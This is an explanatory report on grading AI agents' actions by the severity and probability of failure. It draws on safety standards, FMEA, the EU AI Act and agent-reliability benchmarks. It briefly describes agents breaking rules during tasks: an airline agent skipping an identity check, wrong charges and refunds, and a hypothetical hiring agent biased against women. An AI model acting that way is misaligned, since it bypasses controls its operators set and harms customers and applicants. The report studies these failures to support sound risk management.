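# Useful and dangerous automation: classifying AI-driven tools by the severity of their failures

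## What is classified, and the basic calculation

AI agents are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code, changing records or sending messages. An organisation that uses one has to decide which work it may do unattended. The agent's error rate is not enough to decide this, because the harm from an error can range from almost nothing to the ruin of a company, depending on the task.

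Suppose an agent finds and deletes unused cloud resources (rented servers, disks and databases that nobody needs any more). Each correct deletion is worth $5 to the owner, and 0.5% of deletions are wrong. In a test environment, a wrong deletion destroys a copy of some data, which an engineer rebuilds at a cost of $200. The average loss per deletion is 0.005 × $200 = $1, well below $5, so the agent is useful. If the owner runs the same agent, with the same error rate, on the systems that hold customers' records, a wrong deletion destroys a customer database and costs $200,000. The average loss is then $1,000 per deletion, so the agent is dangerous. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

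### The terms and the rule

An action is one operation that an agent carries out through a tool, such as one deletion. A failure is an action that does something its owner did not want, whether or not the tool worked as built. For example, a delete command may run correctly but remove a database that looked idle only because its one user opens it at the end of each quarter.

The severity of a failure, written L, is the loss it causes, including loss to people other than the owner. Those people may be unable to recover it. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that providers often disclaim liability for consequential damages, leaving users with the loss. An owner who counts only what the company has to pay will set L too low.

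The failure probability p is the chance that one action fails. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, p × L, which is what failures cost per action on average over a long run. With b for the benefit of an action, the first rule is:

automate when b > p × L

Strictly, the left side should be (1 − p) × b, or $4.975, because only correct deletions earn the $5, but the difference is too small to matter here. The break-even severity under this rule is b / p, which is $1,000 for this agent. Wrongly deleting a test copy costs a fifth of that amount, while wrongly deleting a customer database costs two hundred times that amount.

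The benefit b must be the gain over the next best option, which may not be doing nothing. Suppose a plain script that deletes only resources past their expiry date would capture $4 of the $5 with almost no errors. The agent then adds only $1 per deletion, so even in the test environment it only breaks even. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly states that some uses are better served by fixed workflows than by agents. Xu and colleagues add the insurance premium and the cost of controls to the right-hand side, so automation is acceptable when the expected benefit exceeds these plus the remaining risk. Without insurance or controls, this reduces to the rule above.

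The view of risk as a combination of probability and consequence is older than AI agents. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave it a general form, with examples from nuclear power and the transport of spent fuel. In their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Each possible course of events yields a triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. For the agent in the test environment, the set has one harmful scenario, the wrong deletion of a test copy, with a probability of 0.005 and damage of $200. The product p × L reduces that triplet to a single number.

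### Why the unit is the action in its setting

The agent was identical in both environments, with the same model and the same error rate, but it fell into a different class in each. A single classification of the whole product would therefore be wrong in one of them.

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into four components: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment in which it runs. A change in any of them can change how much harm a mistake does. Anthropic gives the example of an agent on a corporate laptop inside a company network, which can reach different data and has different stakes from the same agent on a personal phone. Anthropic's products therefore let users set permissions for each action. A user can let the agent read a calendar at any time but require approval before it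 sends an invitation.

Xu and colleagues reach a similar view in their work on insurance. They price risk by the episode, meaning one customer, one task and the record of the agent's tool calls, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. When they simulated charging all customers of a product the same price, those with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial deployments underpaid by up to $55,000. These amounts depend on asset values and severity tables that the researchers had to assume, because there is no history of settled claims on AI agents yet. But a single price would produce some mispricing whenever customers of the same product stand to lose different amounts.

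Classifying single actions can miss the harm caused by a sequence of individually harmless steps, as when an agent reads a file of passwords and later posts its working notes on a public page. The setting of an action therefore has to include what the agent has already done, along with the system it touches and the people who depend on that system. An episode captures such sequences better, but the action is the more practical unit to classify because an owner can grant or refuse permission for each one.

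Five variables move an action from one class to the other. The example has so far changed only severity, from $200 to $200,000. Reliability sets p, and an agent that is reliable on tidy test systems may be less so on a live one that ten teams have modified. Reversibility determines whether a wrongly deleted database is lost for good or can be restored in an hour. Human oversight can stop some wrong actions before they take effect, but it takes up the reviewer's time. Scale multiplies the failures, and many of them can happen before anyone notices the first. In a similar list from IMDA, reversibility and the scope of an agent's actions affect impact, while autonomy and the complexity of the task affect likelihood.

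### What agents do in practice

There is little direct evidence on how agents' current work divides between harmless and dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. A tool call is one use of one tool, so it is close to an action as defined above. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

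Anthropic had Claude rate each call for risk on a scale from 1, where an error has no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm, then averaged the scores over clusters of similar calls. The vast majority were low. Automated health checks on computer systems averaged 1.1, deploying bug fixes to live web applications 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4. The highest score among the published examples, 6.0, was for hidden code for stealing access keys, though Anthropic suspects that many such calls were security tests. Only 0.8% of all calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

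These figures have serious limits, most of which Anthropic lists itself. They cover only one provider. Claude made the ratings, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Claude saw each call in isolation, without the rest of its sequence or any review the customer might do afterwards. Long jobs with many calls, such as repeated edits to files, count for more in the sample than short ones. The scores are useful only for comparing calls, so nobody can convert a 4.4 into dollars and use it as L.

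Even if the 0.8% figure is accurate, such a small share of actions can cause most of the expected loss. Suppose that the deletion agent works in both environments, that 0.8% of its deletions concern customer databases and the rest test copies, and that it errs on 0.5% of each. The customer databases then account for 89% of the expected loss, and the average expected loss per deletion rises to about $9, exceeding the $5 benefit. An owner who considered only this average would switch the agent off, but assessing the two kinds of deletion separately would allow the owner to withhold only the customer databases and keep 99.2% of the work.

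*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, counts tools instead of calls, which lets it cover more than one provider. Stein collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Of these, 67% were for software development and other IT work. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period. Most of these tools supported medium-stakes occupations, but the number of servers offering tools for making payments grew from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026.

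Downloads are only a proxy for use because they count installations, and Stein could match them to only 3,854 of 19,388 tool servers. The "medium" in this study is compatible with the "low" in Anthropic's because Stein graded the occupation that a tool supports, using a survey of how much workers' decisions matter. Stein found that tools in high-stakes occupations mostly handle the less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. The occupation is therefore a poor guide to the severity of a single action, for the same reason that the product is. The growth in tools that change things is more informative, and it means that Anthropic's findings from the start of 2026 may already understate the severity.

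### When the expected loss is not enough

Kaplan and Garrick did not accept p × L as a definition of risk. They called "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "probability and consequence", because the product treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same thing. (The product often travels under their names anyway. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute it to them when they build a safety score from the probability of a violation times its expected severity.)

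For the deletion agent, a 0.5% chance of losing $200 and a one-in-200,000 chance of losing $200,000 both have an expected loss of $1, so both satisfy the rule at $5 per deletion. Treating them alike may be sensible for a large company that makes millions of deletions, because its losses average out. But the first $200,000 loss would bankrupt a company with $150,000 in the bank, before later savings could cover it. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes the same asymmetry among adopters of automation. Benefits build up gradually over many successes, while failures cause sudden damage that is hard to reverse, so the people who evaluate agents focus more on the worst case than on the average.

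One remedy is to add a second condition. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) sets a threshold H of unacceptable loss and a largest tolerated probability ε of exceeding it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) likewise lets an agent proceed only if the expected loss and the probability of a large loss both stay under their limits. For the deletion agent the pair reads:

automate when b > p × L and Pr(loss > H) ≤ ε

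With H at $150,000 and ε at one in a million, the one-in-200,000 deletion fails the test despite its $1 expected loss, and it would still fail with a larger b. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint for a similar reason. They keep it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. H and ε have to be set outside the calculation, based on what the owner can survive and what the other people affected would accept.

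The rule also needs a value for p, and often nobody has a good one. An agent that errs on 5% of deletions still has a 36% chance of getting its first twenty right, so a short clean record is weak evidence of reliability. Kaplan and Garrick treated probability as a measure of a state of knowledge, and held that missing data are no reason to give up on it. They proposed adding an "other" category, with its own probability, for scenarios the analysts had not thought of. The calculation is then possible, but how reliable the answer is depends on L. At $200 a failure, the agent would still pay for itself if the true p were almost five times the assumed 0.5%. At $200,000 a failure, it would do so only if p were below one in 40,000, which a trial of a few hundred deletions cannot show.

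## How the severity of a failure is graded

The calculation so far has used a known loss, L, of $200 or $200,000. An owner deciding about a real agent rarely has such a figure, because the loss depends, for example, on what a deleted database held and who needed it. Safety engineers had the same problem with weapons, chemical plants, cars and aircraft, so they sorted failures into a few broad classes and set stricter requirements for the worse ones.

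### The military scale

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) has four severity categories. A mishap that could meet any one of a category's criteria belongs in that category or a more severe one.

| Category | Harm to people | Environmental damage | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
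| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

On this scale, wrongly deleting a test copy is negligible, and wrongly deleting a customer database, at a cost of $200,000, is marginal. These thresholds suit an organisation with the Pentagon's budget, but a company with $150,000 in the bank would not survive that $200,000 loss. The Department lets its programmes adapt the definitions with formal approval. A small company would also need its own definitions, with the top category starting at the loss that would end the business.

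The scale also grades probability. An appendix suggests numbers for the levels: Frequent is a chance of at least one in 10, Probable is one in 100 to one in 10, Occasional is one in 1,000 to one in 100, Remote is one in a million to one in 1,000, and Improbable is anything lower. A sixth level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard no longer exists. A matrix then assigns each combination of severity and probability a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. A catastrophic mishap always rates at least Medium unless engineers eliminate the hazard.

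The deletion agent has a 0.5% chance of failure per deletion, which puts it in the Occasional level. The matrix then rates the risk as Low for test copies and Medium for customer databases. Over a run of 1,000 deletions, however, the chance of at least one wrong deletion is 99%, which counts as Frequent and raises the two ratings to Medium and Serious. The agent is the same in both calculations, so a probability level means little until the owner states the unit of exposure, such as one deletion or a run of 1,000. The Department requires its programmes to document the numerical definitions they use.

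The cut-offs have no deep justification. According to a 2005 talk published by NDIA, the US defence industry's association, a committee chose the similar numbers in the previous version of the standard. One in a million came from munitions work, where it seemed unachievable. The committee had too few levels to separate them all by factors of ten, so Remote covers a thousandfold range. Users also move the boundaries. In a supplement for one of its test centres, the US Air Force (2026) raises software risks from Serious, their grade in the standard, to High. The classes help decide which hazards deserve attention first, but they cannot replace an estimate of p × L where one is available.

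For software, the Department leaves probability out of the initial assessment. Engineers combine the severity category with a software control category, which describes how much the software can do before something else intervenes. There are five, and the deletion agent could be built to fit any of the first four:

- Autonomous: the agent deletes immediately and nothing can stop it in time.
- Semi-autonomous: the agent deletes after a delay, during which an independent mechanism can detect the error and intervene.
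- Redundant fault tolerant: the agent issues the command, but a person or another system has to complete it.
- Influential: the agent only lists resources that an engineer might want to delete.
- No safety impact: the software has no bearing on any hazard.

If a mishap could be catastrophic, autonomous and semi-autonomous software both need the most rigorous treatment: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. For software that only influences a decision, engineers can skip the analysis of design and code. A high criticality means that the engineers must put more work into checking the design, not that the design is unacceptable. This approach suits agents well because an owner usually knows what an agent has permission to do long before knowing how often it fails.

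Once the checks are complete, the Department's guidance grades any remaining software defect partly by the number of barriers left to prevent a mishap. A defect that could lead to a catastrophic or critical mishap is a High risk if no independent interlock remains, Serious if one interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain, and Low if three remain. A human approval therefore counts as one of the three barriers needed for a Low rating.

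### Targets for protective systems, cars and aircraft

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, grades a protective function by how much it must reduce risk. Engineers estimate the risk without the function, compare it with the risk they are willing to tolerate, and assign a safety integrity level (SIL) based on the gap. Each level requires ten times as much risk reduction as the one below it.

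| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The same arithmetic applies to the deletion agent. Without protection, one in every 200 of its deletions wrongly removes a customer database. Suppose the owner will tolerate one in 100,000, which reduces the expected loss to $2. An independent check then has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it can miss at most one in 500 wrong deletions. For a rarely used function, that would be SIL 2.

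A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a protective function in a particular installation, so calling a heat exchanger or a piece of software "SIL 3" is a mistake, as is giving a whole AI product one class. IEC 61508 also limits how reliable designers can assume the ordinary control system to be. Unless they build that system to the standard as well, they may not claim that it has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Without this limit, a designer could justify a weak safeguard by claiming that the controller almost never fails. An owner who skips a check because the vendor reports a tiny error rate relies on the same reasoning.

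The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The draft of the next one, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), clarifies how AI fits into the scope. However, its general part sets AI-related requirements only for hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to outside guidance for the rest. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association says it expects the new edition in early 2027.

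ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, uses three ratings. Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that may be or probably are fatal. Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, not how often the part fails. Controllability, from C1 to C3, is how hard it is for the driver or other people to avoid the harm. A total loss of braking on a motorway would rate S3, E4 and C3, which yields the strictest level, ASIL D. Lowering any rating by one step lowers the result by one level, through C, B and A to ordinary quality management. A potentially fatal hazard can therefore get no safety level if the situation is rare and nearly every driver can cope with it.

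The car standard is more specific than the military one about what to do at each level. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car standard in defence projects because the military standard offers little detail on how mitigation should vary with risk.

Aviation has the best-known target. As Rabanser and colleagues mention in their survey of safety practices, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This target applies to each way an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically. Regulators derived it from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused a tenth of these accidents, or about one per ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has around 100 potentially catastrophic failure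 conditions and divided this rate between them. Less severe failures have looser targets, such as one in 100,000 flight hours for those the FAA classes as "major". Showing that a failure rate meets its target is a separate problem, and no test flight programme could directly show a rate of one in a billion.

### Why multiplying scores goes wrong

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding failures before they happen. A team goes through a design or process step by step and writes down how each step could fail, what would follow, what might cause the failure and which controls exist. For the deletion agent, the team might write that the agent could delete a database that looks idle, and a customer would then lose its records. The cause would be a usage check that covers only the last 30 days, and the control would be an engineer who reads a daily list of planned deletions.

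Traditionally, the team then gives each line three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection, where a high detection score means the controls are unlikely to detect the problem. The team multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number and works on the highest numbers first. A lost customer database with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets 40. A deleted log file that an engineer wanted to keep, with scores of 4, 4 and 4, gets 64, so the team deals with the log file first.

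Multiplying the scores is unsound because they are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. If the team had numbered the worst severity 20 instead of 10 and kept the severities in the same order, the database would have scored 80 and moved ahead of the log file. The order of work should not depend on how the team numbers the ranks. Multiplying p by L avoids this problem because ratios of probabilities and losses are meaningful. A loss of $200,000 is a thousand times a loss of $200, and a probability of 2% is twice a probability of 1%.

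The same weakness can appear in newer measures. Rabanser and colleagues score harm by weighting low-severity violations at 0.25, medium at 0.5 and high at 1. One high-severity violation counts as much as four low-severity ones, although in the deletion example the worse failure does a thousand times more damage. They grade each task by its worst violation but average over all tasks with violations, so a catastrophe affects the score less as the number of tasks with only minor violations grows. They limit the effect of these flaws by treating safety as a separate hard constraint.

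In 2019, the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, replaced the risk priority number in their joint FMEA handbook with a lookup table. The table assigns each combination of scores a high, medium or low action priority, giving most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection. Scores of 10, 4 and 2 multiply to 80 but receive high priority, while 5, 4 and 5 multiply to 100 and receive low priority. The customer database, with scores of 10, 2 and 2, still receives low priority, the same as the log file, because the failure is rare and the controls would probably catch it. An owner who wants every potential catastrophe examined needs a separate rule based on severity alone, like the one in the military matrix, which never rates a potential catastrophe below Medium.

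FMEA is still useful without scores. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt it to agents by listing failure modes with their causes, warning signs and controls. For unsafe actions, the causes include excess permissions, a mistaken target and the lack of a way to roll back. The warning signs include an attempted destructive command, and the controls include a gate outside the agent that checks each action. A table like this does not rank the failures, but the owner can then assign a probability and a loss to each scenario it lists.

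### The EU AI Act's classification by use

The European Union's AI Act defines risk much as engineers do, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. But legislators graded the risks in advance by area of use, so a company does not calculate either one to classify its system. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places a longer list of uses in a high-risk class with duties that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Some other systems, such as chatbots, only have to meet transparency rules, and most have no specific duties.

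A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a toy, or be such a product itself, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Or its purpose may fall under one of eight areas:

- biometric identification and categorisation
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
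- access to essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the courts and democratic processes

Within these areas, the Act names particular uses. It exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk of harm, unless they profile people.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

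Classification by use misses differences between actions. The deletion agent tidies up servers, a use that is not on the list unless the agent serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure. High-risk duties would therefore not normally apply in either environment, even though a failure would be more severe in one than in the other. Within a listed area, the high-risk category can also cover minor actions, since a hiring system that ranks applicants may also correct the spelling of their addresses. The Act's reliance on intended purpose is harder to apply to general-purpose agents, because an employee can ask an agent that sorts files in the morning to rank job applicants in the afternoon. A company that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, but it must notice the change to carry them out.

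Classification by action misses harm that shows up only across many decisions. Moving one application to a "rejected" folder is a small change to a record that anyone can reverse and that costs the employer almost nothing. An agent that does this slightly more often to women than to equally qualified men causes serious harm over 10,000 applications, yet no single move looks wrong. A list of sensitive areas catches this case because it flags the system based on whose lives are affected, before anyone examines its tool calls. An owner can use both methods by setting a minimum level of care based on the area of use and adding more based on the individual action.

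### What a scale built on money leaves out

The definition of L includes losses to people other than the owner, but a monetary scale can easily leave them out. The Department of Defense counts the costs of repair and replacement, environmental cleanup, injuries, environmental liabilities and any known fines, but not a customer's lost business. Suppose the deleted database served 400 small firms and each loses $2,000 of work that it cannot recover from the owner. Adding their $800,000 to the owner's $200,000 brings the total loss to $1 million, which moves the failure from marginal to critical.

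The military standard requires engineers to consider effects on the public when they identify hazards. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a definition of civilian harm that the Department added in 2023. The definition covers death, injury and damage to civilian objects, and extends as far as practicable to essential services. But it concerns military operations during hostilities, so it doesn't cover a case where a maintenance agent destroys a customer's records.

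Violations of rights are harder still to put a price on. When a system wrongly refuses someone a public benefit, that person loses more than the payment, and a leaked medical record may cause no measurable financial loss. The military scale has no criterion for privacy or discrimination, but an owner could add a column for rights. The criteria in each row are alternatives, so a single death makes a mishap catastrophic without anyone having to convert a life into dollars. The owner could likewise decide, for example, that unlawfully refusing someone a benefit is always at least critical. Placing each violation takes judgement, but the column makes that judgement visible, whereas a purely monetary scale implicitly counts non-financial harm as zero.

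Slow harms have no obvious moment of failure. An agent that updates customer records might introduce a small error each day until nobody can tell which entries are right. Staff who no longer do a task themselves may lose the skill to notice when the agent does it badly. The usual form of FMEA is poorly suited to such harms because each line describes a distinct event. The military standard makes an exception for environmental damage from planned events, which it counts as a mishap even when everything works as intended. An owner can apply the same idea to agents by assessing a year of normal operation as a separate scenario with its own loss.

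### Typical and worst credible harm

The consequences of the same failure can also vary widely. Pan and colleagues describe the severity of agents' failures as commonly heavy-tailed, meaning most failures are benign while a few are catastrophic. Suppose 99 of 100 wrongly deleted customer databases cost $50,000 each and the hundredth costs $15 million, because it held the only record of what thousands of people were owed. The average is still about $200,000, so the expected loss per deletion remains $1,000. But the grade on the military scale depends on which of these figures the owner uses.

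| Figure used for severity | Loss | Severity category | Probability per deletion | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | $50,000 | Negligible | 0.005 (Occasional) | Low |
| Average | $200,000 | Marginal | 0.005 (Occasional) | Medium |
| Worst credible | $15 million | Catastrophic | 0.00005 (Remote) | Serious |

All three rows describe the same agent working on the same databases. The probability is lower in the last row because only one wrong deletion in 100 has the worst outcome. An owner who multiplied the $15 million by the full 0.005 would get an expected loss of $75,000 per deletion, which is 75 times too high. Each loss should be paired with its own probability, as in Kaplan and Garrick's triplets.

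In the rule b > p × L, L should be the average loss, including rare disasters. Estimates based on experience tend to be too low. After 20 wrong deletions, there is still an 82% chance that none was the expensive kind, in which case the company would estimate L from its records at $50,000, a quarter of the true average. For the second condition, which limits the probability of an unacceptable loss, the owner needs to know the worst credible harm, which is also the better basis for a severity category. The military standard similarly defines severity by potential consequences and introduces the criteria for every category with "could result in".

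A practical test for whether a loss is "credible" is whether someone can trace it step by step from the agent's permissions and the data it can reach. Without some limit on the term, every action would count as a possible catastrophe. An agent with credentials for the live systems could credibly destroy a customer database, even if it has been instructed to stay in the test environment, whereas an agent whose credentials open only the test environment could not. The Department of Defense similarly advises against relying on procedures and training alone when a mishap could be critical or catastrophic.

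The team that wants to use the agent should not choose the figure alone, because it gains from the automation and using a typical loss makes its case look better. The vendor has the same incentive and knows less about the data. In US military programmes, a designated authority has to accept each risk before anyone is exposed to it. For Serious and High risks, a user representative of equivalent rank must formally agree first. For the deletion agent, the closest equivalent is the person responsible for the customer records, with the power to refuse. That person still works for the company, so customers should estimate their own losses where possible. For example, the company could ask them when they sign the contract what a lost database would cost them.

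## How often the tool fails, and how well that is known

The other factor in p × L is the failure probability, p, which the deletion example assumed to be 0.5%. In practice, an owner usually starts from a published average, the share of tasks that an agent completes on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Subtracting that share from 100% seems to give p. By that estimate, an agent that completes 80% of its tasks would make one wrong deletion in five.

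The subtraction can overstate or understate how often the tool fails. If the agent cannot tell whether a database is in use and stops to ask an engineer, it fails the benchmark task but deletes nothing. Pan and colleagues count stopping or asking for help as reliable behaviour when a system lacks the information it needs. Rabanser and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an airline's service agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. A benchmark that scores only the final booking counts this as a success, although a stranger who guessed the reference could have made the same change.

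An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks fail. Suppose two agents that delete databases each complete 80% of their tasks. One always fails on databases with no named owner and always succeeds on the rest, while the other fails on a different fifth of the tasks each time. The first agent's operator can withhold the databases with no named owner and automate the other deletions, but the second agent's operator can't do this because nobody can predict which deletions will go wrong.

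### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control assess reliability. They used these practices to derive four dimensions and twelve metrics of reliability for AI agents. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
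| | Trajectory, by type | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Trajectory, by order | Whether the actions come in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady cost and running time are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy kept under reworded instructions |
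| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Both of these together, from the squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

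The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The newest models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web, handles files and reasons over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Every agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

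**Consistency.** If an agent passes a task in a share p̂ of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

and the overall figure is the average over all tasks. Passing five runs out of five scores 1, four out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04. Failing all five also scores 1, because the agent is then perfectly repeatable. Of the two agents with 80% success, the one that always fails on the same tasks scores 1.0. The other would score 0.36 if it passed exactly four runs in five on every task. An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave 0 to any task without a unanimous result, so its consistency scores are not comparable with the corrected ones.

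On Princeton's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over both benchmarks. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of tasks and scored 0.80, while the agent that scored 0.55 completed 50.3%. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs.

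**Predictability.** After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. To measure calibration, they sorted the tasks into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence c̄ in each bin with the share of successes ȳ:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b and N is the total number of tasks. Suppose the deletion agent makes 100 deletions. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and right on 70% of those, and it is 50% confident in the other 40 and right on half. The first bin has a gap of 0.20 and holds 60% of the tasks, and the second has no gap, so calibration is 1 − (0.60 × 0.20) = 0.88.

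An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which tasks to check. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is the share of pairs, each made of one success and one failure, in which the agent was more confident about the success, and guessing gives 0.5.

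Calibration had clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but discrimination had not improved as much. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, with 80% accuracy, scored 0.54 for discrimination. On τ-bench, excluding the tasks with the lowest confidence scores hardly raised the success rate of most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest gain. An airline could not have relied on most of these agents to identify the requests that needed a person.

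**Robustness.** The agents performed well when tools failed or formats changed, although the tests covered only a few of the changes that occur in practice. Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more, particularly on GAIA. Prompt robustness scores on the dashboard ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, where 1 means no loss of accuracy. An owner's trial with one carefully written instruction may therefore not predict how the agent behaves when forty employees each phrase the request differently.

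**Safety.** The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those violations)

with the weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. In Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an OpenAI model broke a rule in 5.1% of tasks with an average weight of 0.625, which gives 0.968. The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

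The formula can give the same score to agents whose violations cost very different amounts. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 10% of tasks scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975, and so does one that commits high-severity violations in 2.5% of tasks (1 − 0.025 × 1). If a low-severity violation costs $200 and a high-severity one costs $200,000, the first agent's violations cost an average of $20 per task and the second's cost $5,000.

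Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint outside the overall score, which averages only the other three dimensions. If safety were included, a fall in safety from 1.00 to 0.90 would lower the average by only 0.025, and slightly steadier running costs could make up for it. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that banks similarly refuse to approve any agent that falls below a safety floor, however good its average performance. Neither rule removes the tie at 0.975, so an owner should check violation rate and severity separately.

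The severity grades are also lenient. The researchers instructed another model, GPT-4o, to rate each error from 0 to 10 and to score exposure of personal data between 6 and 8, a range labelled "high". They then converted scores above 5.5 and up to 8 to "medium", with a weight of 0.5.

### How far the results reach

Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Accuracy rose much faster, but part of the gap is due to the overall score's narrower range. An agent that fails almost every task still gets credit for failing consistently, so the dashboard's scores run only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80%. The separate metrics are more informative, and they show real gains in calibration and compliance but weak ones in consistency and discrimination.

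The study covers two benchmarks with one agent design for each, and notes that other designs could behave differently. The sample is also small for judging rare disasters, with 130 runs per model on the airline tasks (26 tasks, five runs each).

Tests on newer models show a similar gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for access to internal software. Programs checked the records each attempt produced for wrong, missing or extra changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts but passed all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks. For Kimi K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%, so the two models were about nine points apart on single attempts and about thirty points apart on passing all 20.

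Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 attempts on nearly half of the 507 tasks, so all its failures were on the rest. If its chance of passing had been 66.5% on every task, it would have passed all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of them, or effectively none. This is good news for owners, who can automate the dependable tasks if they can identify them. Counting error messages will not be enough to do that, because many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the records.

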